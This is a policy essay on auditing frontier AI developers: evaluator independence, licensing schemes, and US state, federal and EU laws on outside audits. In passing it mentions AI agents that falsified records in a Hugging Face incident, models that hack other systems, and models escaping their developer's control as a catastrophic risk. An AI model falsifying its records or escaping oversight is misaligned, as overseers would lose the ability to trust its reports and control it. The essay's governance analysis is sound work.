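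Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between a developer and its evaluator. US law already requires a one-year wait before a member of an audit team can take a senior finance job at the client. For AI, a two-year ban on evaluators joining any developer might deter the best researchers from becoming evaluators. A ban on developers' staff becoming evaluators would exclude people who know where a developer's problems are likely to be. Barring evaluators only from examining their former employer would do less harm. The employee who left Anthropic for METR could then examine OpenAI immediately but would have to wait before examining Anthropic. Even this rule would hurt a team of six if two of its members had to stand aside.

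The ban on consulting has the best precedent. An evaluator that helped design a safeguard should not judge whether it works, as Desai also argues. But much useful evaluation resembles advice. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its sabotage report, and a ban should not prevent that. A workable rule might let evaluators point out faults but not sell fixes for them.

A strict ban would also exclude some of the organisations that could expand fastest. Accenture is one of Anthropic's chosen evaluators, but in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to help large companies adopt Claude. This gives Accenture a commercial interest in Claude's success, so it is not a third party in the usual sense. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that Curi lists among the firms that evaluate AI for clients, might have a similar conflict if it also advised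 developers. Excluding such firms would leave the work to small nonprofits for at least a few years, while allowing them would mean accepting the sort of conflict that Congress banned after Enron.

Governments could ease the shortage by paying to train more evaluators, and Anthropic has asked governments and industry to ensure that evaluators have funding. Until then, the easiest improvement may be to limit the developer's power to dismiss its evaluator. A contract could run for a fixed term, let the evaluator publish its reasons if it left early, and allow the developer to end it only with an outside body's consent. This would require no additional experts and would answer the most widely applicable objection to METR's position.

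## Licensing and supervising the auditors

If a developer needs an outside body's consent to dismiss its evaluator, someone has to create that body. It could also decide who may evaluate frontier developers, and it could check the quality of the evaluations. In 2026, California gave a state agency some of these jobs, two members of Congress proposed giving a federal agency more of them, and the leading developers discussed creating a body of their own.

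The idea of licensing private organisations to check AI developers draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argued that governments lack the specialised knowledge to write good rules for AI, while self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. They proposed that governments license private regulators and decide what those regulators must achieve, while the regulators compete for developers' business.

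### How a regulatory market works

The government begins by setting an outcome. In the biological weapons case, it might require that no more than one expert attack in 100 gets dangerous help from a model, without saying how developers should meet that limit. It then licenses private regulators that can show a credible way of achieving the outcome. One might attack each model every month, another might monitor live conversations, and a third might make developers remove certain research papers from their training data.

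Every frontier developer must hire a licensed regulator and follow its rules. A developer may switch to another regulator that achieves the same outcome with less disruption. The government tests the results. If five attacks in 100 succeed against one regulator's clients, that regulator loses its licence and its clients have to find another.

Private regulators in this scheme have a bigger role than auditors, because they write the detailed rules as well as check compliance. A regulator can win customers by offering a cheaper or more effective method, which gives regulators a reason to keep inventing better ones as the technology changes. Legal services in England and Wales work a little like this. A public board oversees several approved regulators, and some law businesses can choose between them.

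### How the market could fail

Developers would be choosing their own regulators, much as the factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. The scheme relies on the threat of revoking regulators' licences to keep them strict. Suppose a regulator could earn an extra $4 million a year by going easy on its clients, and losing its licence would cost $40 million. Going easy pays unless the government has at least a one in ten chance each year of catching it.

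The threat of losing a license has to be believable. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left only four accounting firms big enough to audit most large multinationals. When one of them, KPMG, admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and deferred the criminal charge. Many observers thought the prosecutors were afraid of losing another large firm. A government with only two or three licensed AI regulators would be under similar pressure to forgive them.

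Measurement is probably the most serious problem, because a government that can't measure outcomes can't catch lenient regulators. Crashes involving self-driving cars are common enough to count, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never. Suppose the government wants each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe to stay below one in 1,000 a year, and a careless regulator lets six developers each run a risk of one in 100 a year. The chance of no catastrophe is still 94% in the first year and 74% over five years. If none occurred, the government would probably renew the regulator's licence.

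It could instead measure something more frequent, such as the share of attacks that succeed. But regulators and developers would then focus on that number, and it might improve more than safety does.

A market for regulators also needs enough customers. If six developers had to buy from three regulators, each regulator would have two clients on average, and losing one would halve its income. Licensing a single regulator would remove the temptation to compete on leniency, but also most of the reason for having a market. Extending the duty to buy to hospitals and banks that use AI would bring in many more customers. But overseeing them takes different expertise, and a regulator that is good at checking hospital software may not be able to assess a frontier model.

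### A board that inspects the auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) after Enron collapsed. An accounting firm must register with the board before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the financial markets, appoints the board's members. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so an unhappy audit firm can't cut off its funding.

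The PCAOB inspects audit firms annually if they have more than 100 listed clients, and most others at least once every three years. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's finished audits, read the working papers, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm or revoke its registration.

There is some evidence that inspecting auditors works. For years, several foreign governments refused to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, so researchers could compare auditors it could inspect with those it could not. The accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux reported in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

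Inspection has not made auditors reliable, however. In 2023, the board's staff found that auditors lacked sufficient evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the share across all audits is probably lower. Audit firms also have a strong incentive to find out which audits the inspectors will pick. KPMG obtained confidential inspection lists through former PCAOB employees it had hired, altered some of its past work, and paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

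A supervisor of this kind would suit AI in one respect, since it doesn't depend on having many buyers or competing regulators. It could repeat part of an evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But PCAOB inspectors compare each audit with detailed auditing standards, and frontier AI has no such standards. The supervisor would also need staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one, and would have to hire many of them from the few organisations it supervises.

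### Hassabis's industry body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, used *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* to propose a body that would test AI models itself. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join and fund FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees FINRA and approves its rules.

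Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and a new body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work. Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

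Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasted this voluntary start with Amodei's plan, under which a federal agency could block releases from its first day.

A single tester would prevent developers from shopping around for a lenient one. Thirty days is short, though, given that METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The new body could run a good set of tests on a finished model in a month, but could hardly investigate how the company had trained it.

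Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, object to letting companies pay for their own evaluators, which they compare to the arrangement that discredited the credit rating agencies in 2008. Like Duffy, they do not object to the FINRA model as such, but they note a continuing worry that the public members of FINRA's board, who outnumber the industry members, come to share the industry's priorities.

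Nguyen and colleagues propose that only funders outside the industry pay for defining "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND, would carry out the evaluations. Each company would promise funding and access together for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This multi-year commitment seems the most valuable part of the proposal, because a body that depends on voluntary access can lose it whenever its findings become inconvenient.

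They also point out two problems that FINRA has never had. Some test results would be national security secrets, and a body with early access to every frontier model would be among the world's most attractive targets for spies. They recommend agreeing on separate levels of disclosure before the first classified finding. They would also certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single test of a single model. This approach has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001.

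The plan quickly won support from Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, among others (Fortune, 2026). Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop, based on FINRA (cited in Nguyen et al.).

In September, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on Hassabis's idea, but that there was no consensus on how to proceed.

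Some of their competitors were hostile to the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel". Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them.

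Gomez has a commercial interest in the answer, but the worry is reasonable. If three market leaders decided when a rival could release a model, they would have more power over that rival than any auditor has. In finance, the SEC guards against this by approving FINRA's rules. An equivalent for AI would need a government agency that understood the tests well enough to notice when a rule protected the incumbents more than the public.

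### California's SB 813

California's SB 813 started out fairly close to a regulatory market. In an early version, the state's Attorney General would have designated private organisations for renewable three-year terms. Each would have set its own safety requirements, certified the models that met them, and decertified those that no longer did. The scheme would have been voluntary, but certification would have given developers some protection in court. Legislators later removed that protection from the bill.

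By June 2026, the bill called for a seven-member state commission to write two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and one for best practice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. Legislators later dropped the commission too.

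Governor Gavin Newsom signed what remained of SB 813 on 9 September, together with a companion bill, AB 1405. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how to judge them, and when to suspend or remove IVOs. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

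An applicant proposes its own tests and methods. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. When the agency writes the rules for removing an IVO, it must consider misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO may hold the secrets of several rival companies. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any change in its funding that bears on its independence.

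An independent verification organization (IVO) may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, but an IVO could still win repeat business by being lenient.

The enacted law keeps IVOs but lacks two essential parts of Hadfield and Clark's scheme. California does not set an outcome that IVOs must achieve, and no developer has to hire an IVO. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, had supported the June version because the state would have set goals such as safety and privacy, and accredited experts would have checked whether AI systems met them.

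*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements", but neither bill requires a developer to undergo an audit. Demand for IVOs will have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. A hospital might well insist on an assessment before it buys a chatbot, but customers are unlikely to ask for an assessment of a model that the developer uses only internally.

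### The auditor registry

AB 1405 makes registration compulsory for auditors. Under the text published by CalMatters (*AB 1405*, 2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without being on it. The term covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. In its reviews of Anthropic, METR mostly assessed how dangerous the company's models were, so similar work might fall outside the rule.

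Registering involves less scrutiny than getting a licence. An auditor pays a fee and submits its contact details, the laws it audits against, any accreditations, a description of its services, and an operating procedure that names the standards it uses. The agency does not examine the auditor's competence before registering it, and the registry must state that California does not endorse any auditor.

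The rules of conduct are stricter. Auditors may not assess their own work, or seek or accept a job at a company while auditing it. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company and had a significant role in what the firm is auditing. An earlier draft also banned auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

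Every audit report must disclose important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy would investigate complaints against them. This should make auditors available sooner, but it also gives an easier route to accountants, who know a great deal about auditing but, for the most part, very little about testing frontier models.

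Enforcement looks weak next to the PCAOB's. The agency may investigate when somebody reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. It has no duty to inspect finished audits. An audit firm may not punish employees who report it, which will help, but the agency will depend heavily on their reports.

Four business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA, opposed AB 1405. They wrote that the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent", with no standard procedures and no framework for auditors' professional conduct. The Business Software Alliance, another trade group, has long argued similarly against mandatory outside audits of AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this might explain why California had never enacted an audit requirement, though several bills had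 included one.

The description is mostly accurate, but it is a circular argument for delay, because few firms will train AI auditors until someone has to hire them. It better supports regulating auditors first. California has now begun to do this, though its registry is more than two years away.

### Virginia's study

Virginia legislators considered licensing IVOs before they knew whether it was practical. A bill from the Virginia General Assembly (2026) would have required every IVO to obtain a licence from the state's information technology agency. The General Assembly amended the bill to require a study instead, and Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April. Fathom (2026), the nonprofit that also sponsored SB 813, welcomed it as the first IVO legislation to advance in any state and noted that it had passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Legislators may have found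 a study easy to support because it does not commit the state to any further action.

The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) rightly requires the commission to consider early on whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics to determine levels of risk", which a regulatory market needs. The commission must also look at existing standards, other states' practices and the cost. It considers licensing, and which agency should run it, only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026.

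### The Great American AI Act

The most complete licensing scheme is in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal bill that Congress has not passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Operational licence requirement for independent verification organisation* (2026) lists it as under deliberation.

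Under section 112, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would license IVOs. Every large frontier developer (one with more than $500 million in annual revenue) would have to hire an IVO twice a year. The IVO would check whether the developer follows its safety framework and whether the framework is good enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The developer would have to provide unredacted documents, records and access to staff in good time.

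The IVO would send its reports to CAISI and to any state attorney general who asked for them. It could refer violations to the US Attorney General, or to state attorneys general who had opted in. CAISI could revoke an IVO's licence if it seriously failed to stay independent, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, adds that the draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and lets CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal government scale.

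This is much closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal than California's approach is, because developers would have to buy the service and a bad IVO could lose its licence. It has the same weakness, though, because the developer would still hire the IVO. It also lets IVOs decide whether a safety framework is adequate, a decision ARI wants to reserve for the government. With no agreed measure of catastrophic risk, a developer could hire whichever IVO was more lenient.

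The draft would also protect IVOs from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. There is a case for this, because one large claim could bankrupt any of today's evaluators, and few organisations would enter the field facing that risk. But investors can sue an accounting firm over a bad audit, which gives the firm a reason to be careful even when its supervisor isn't checking. Without such lawsuits, nearly all the pressure on IVOs to be careful would have to come from CAISI.

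The frontier developers have moved towards this kind of regime. OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported Illinois's new law requiring annual audits. In 2024, Anthropic wanted industry, government and academics to experiment with outside testing before anyone settled the standards. In its June 2026 framework, it proposed requiring developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law passing, and asked the government to explore licensing evaluators. Under Anthropic's proposal, the evaluator would also publish a review, including its view of any redactions, whereas under the federal draft the IVO's reports would go to officials and CAISI would publish only combined findings.

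Section 121 is more controversial. For three years after enactment, it would override state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still enforce general laws and regulate how people use AI, and victims could still sue under the common law. Section 121 would probably override Illinois's audit requirement, but SB 813 and AB 1405 might survive because they regulate auditors.

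Pre-emption would prevent several states from imposing overlapping audits on the same few companies. ARI and its allies prefer a federal minimum, which would keep a weak or slow federal scheme from leaving the public worse off than before. California gave its agency almost 16 months to write the criteria for IVOs. If CAISI took as long and pre-emption began at once, more than two-fifths of the three years would pass before the first licensed IVO could start work. Congress could avoid this gap by leaving state audit laws in force until the federal audits begin.

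## Who must be audited: laws, bills and pledges

Illinois has the only audit requirement in the United States that applies to frontier AI developers, so none would remain if Congress overrode it. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to DLA Piper (2026), it closely resembles California's and New York's laws in scope and substance, except that neither of those requires an audit. Elsewhere in the country, a frontier developer that hires an auditor does so by choice or because it has promised to.

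### What Illinois requires

The duty to be audited falls on large frontier developers, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The operations total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning. Revenue includes that of affiliated companies, so a rich company can't avoid the duty by putting its research in a subsidiary that sells nothing.

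The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. A single incident must contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not include emotional dependence on a chatbot. It would probably not cover criminals using a model to shut down a hospital's computers either, because a human would be directing the attack.

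Each year, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10 of the Act, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. Section 10 mostly covers the safety framework, in which the developer must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous-capability thresholds, the security of model weights, and risks from models it uses only internally. Illinois does not set any thresholds itself, but the developer must do what it has described.

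This means the auditor mainly checks the developer against its own framework, which can penalise a developer for being precise. Suppose two companies test equally dangerous models, and each model helps experts with a biological weapon in three of 100 attempts. The first company had promised to keep the rate below one in 100, so it has broken its framework and could be fined. The second had promised only to take test results into account, and it did, so it passes. The first company's lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording next year. The Act allows such a change if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

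There are some limits on vagueness. Section 10 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to check what the company tells the public as well as what it does. The auditor could compare a public risk report with the private version, as METR did for Anthropic's estimate of its research speed. An audit against a company's own rules can also reveal serious disagreements, such as the one in METR's review over Anthropic's warning threshold.

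The required audit also does not cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours (section 15) or the whistleblower protections (section 20). A developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, so an auditor would see some of its incident handling, but would not have to check whether the developer had reported every incident it should have.

### Access, independence and publication

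The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything it publishes under the Act. It may insist that the auditor read them on the developer's premises and take no notes. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or testing models. An auditor could reasonably argue that reading about a safeguard does not establish that it works, but a developer might disagree, and the Act provides no way to settle the dispute. An audit based only on documents would not reach AAL-1, the lowest assurance level that Brundage and colleagues propose, because that level includes the auditor's own tests.

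The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also show that it is competent, including by having employed or contracted people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The Act does not define "financial interest". A shareholding would clearly count, but it is less clear whether METR's free use of Anthropic's models or Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would. The Act also does not license auditors, require developers to rotate them, or make auditors wait before taking a job with a client. Gujarat's old system had both recertification and rotation, and its auditors still produced unreliable reports.

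Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the redacted copy. If they ask to see the report, the developer may still redact it. This is strange, since only the Attorney General can sue over a violation. Another provision exempts unredacted reports held by officials from public-records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some of them.

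A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit would cost around $1 million or more, so a developer could skip its first audit and pay no more in fines than the audit would have cost. The embarrassment would probably deter developers more than the fine would. An unfavourable report does not stop a developer from releasing a model.

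The duties to have a framework and to be audited both begin on 1 January 2028, though the audit duty may instead begin 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer. The Act requires the developer to retain an auditor every year but does not set a date for the auditor to finish, so a developer that hired one in December 2028 might not publish anything until well into 2029. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the expertise the law needs.

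### How audits dropped out of earlier bills

California nearly made audits compulsory first. SB 1047, which legislators passed in 2024, would have required annual audits from 2026 for developers of models that took more than $100 million and more than 10^26 operations to train. The Illinois provision on internal controls closely resembles the one in SB 1047, but the California auditor would have had more to check. SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty attacks and similar disasters, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing one. The auditor would therefore have had to apply a standard that the developer had not written. A state board would have issued rules for the audits.

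Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting mainly to how it chose which models to cover. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones, and that regulating only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. This is a fair criticism of a size threshold, but it supports auditing more developers, or different ones, rather than abandoning audits.

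A July 2025 draft of California's next attempt, SB 53, would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before Newsom signed the bill that September. Early versions of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also required audits, but that requirement was also dropped. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must instead publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by truthfully reporting that none were.

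| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties in 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |

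The companies' attitude seems to have made a difference. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported the Illinois law two years later. The Illinois law posed less risk to the company because it omitted SB 1047's general duty of care.

One state's audit could help people elsewhere, because developers generally sell the same models across the country. A hospital in Texas, for example, will be able to read an audit report that only Illinois required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a de facto national standard.

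### The European Union

Most "conformity assessments" under the EU's AI Act, on which the Future of Life Institute based its 2023 call for compulsory certification, are checks that a provider carries out on itself. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use. In one of them, biometrics, an outside body may have to assess a system such as one for facial recognition, but a provider that fully follows the official standards can choose to assess itself. In the other seven areas, self-assessment is the rule. Outside assessment is more common for AI inside products such as medical devices, because existing safety laws often require it.

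The high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They impose extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, but the Act doesn't require outside evaluation.

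The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models as well. A developer can skip the outside tests if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it should allow for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is realistic given how few evaluators exist, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators excuses the developer. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta refused.

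Outside evaluation under the code is narrower than the Illinois audit, because the evaluators test a model and do not have to check whether the company has followed its own rules. But the EU has much stronger enforcement. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $300 million, 300 times the maximum for a first violation in Illinois.

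### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes any problems.

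The accord's structure is sensible and similar to how large companies supervise their finances. It improves on Illinois's approach in one respect, because it covers hacking that falls far short of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, killed nobody and did not cause $1 billion in damage, but it is the sort of problem the accord's auditors should look into.

The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after officials met the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for the controls, and will "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

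The order of these steps is a little awkward, because a company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to finish the standards that the auditor would presumably use. The company writes those standards itself, so the problem with frameworks in Illinois arises here too. The board committee might also meet on the day the standards are due, before the auditor has checked anything against them. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

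The published commitments also don't specify what the auditors may see, who is qualified, or whether the public will learn what they find. A company could meet the December deadline for hiring an external auditor either by contracting a consultancy to read some policies or by giving METR's team another three months inside the company.

The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start". A company that ignored the accord would risk annoying a president who has considerable power over its business, which may well matter more to it than a $1 million fine. But this pressure depends on the President continuing to care, and it would be hard to tell a poor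 audit from a good one. The accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

Because the accord is voluntary, it is unlikely to replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, but only if it requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.

### Proposals in Congress

The most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. It turns one part of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. It would demand more from bigger companies. Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, a "large" developer would also need an outside auditor to certify that it follows its own framework, much as in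 Illinois. A "very large" developer would have to hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its safety practices were good enough.

The top tier addresses the main weakness of the Illinois law, because a vague or lax framework would no longer be enough to pass. It would also make the IVO's job much harder, because there are no agreed criteria for what is good enough. Checking compliance in the middle tier is more realistic with current methods. The bill would create a single national standard for transparency, auditing and incident reports, to prevent what *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, calls "a patchwork of state regulations".

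Germer (2026), an accountant, calls the bill a meaningful step forward in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but argues that oversight will begin too late unless verification is truly independent and records are made at the time. The Hugging Face investigators had this problem with the agents' falsified records, and an annual auditor could not recover logs that nobody kept.

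OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

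The Senate did no better. Bipartisan talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). On 29 September, the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, and a single objection is enough to block such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The episode therefore doesn't show how the Senate would vote. Warner promised to keep trying.

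Amodei's November plan is an outline for legislation, not yet a bill. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block training runs it considered too risky. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This could make audits considerably more useful, because an auditor who reported during the wait could still affect whether the model was used that way. When METR delivered its verdict on Anthropic's mid-July models, Anthropic had long been free to use them for further research.

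### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 provides some evidence of what happens when a government requires AI audits but enforces the rule weakly. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of different sexes and races. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, for example, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Employers must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using software with a low one.

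For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers may not all have been breaking the law. The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer has no such software, has decided that its software doesn't count, or is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues called "null compliance". An employer with embarrassing results also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published audits may make hiring software look fairer than it is.

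The city was not finding the violations either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published a review of the department that enforces the law. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, but it had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% did not reach the right place. Candidates also can't easily complain about software if nobody has told them it rejected them.

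In Illinois, a missing audit report should be easy to notice. Computing power and revenue determine which companies need an audit, and only a few do. Each must file a yearly disclosure statement, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. But developers will use their own judgement in deciding what to redact, and auditors in deciding which deviations are material. An Attorney General's office that relied on complaints could still miss a superficial audit.

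### The objection that there are no auditors

Illinois's law requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing, but no such standards exist for frontier AI. Their absence partly supports the Californian business groups that said AI auditing barely exists as a field.

Financial auditing also began without formal standards. In 1933, Congress began requiring independent accountants to certify the accounts of companies that sold shares to the public, but the American profession did not formally adopt general auditing standards until 1948. In the McKesson & Robbins scandal of 1938, about $19 million of the drug company's $87 million in reported assets turned out not to exist. Its auditors had not inspected the inventory because normal practice didn't require it. The profession made such inspections standard the following year.

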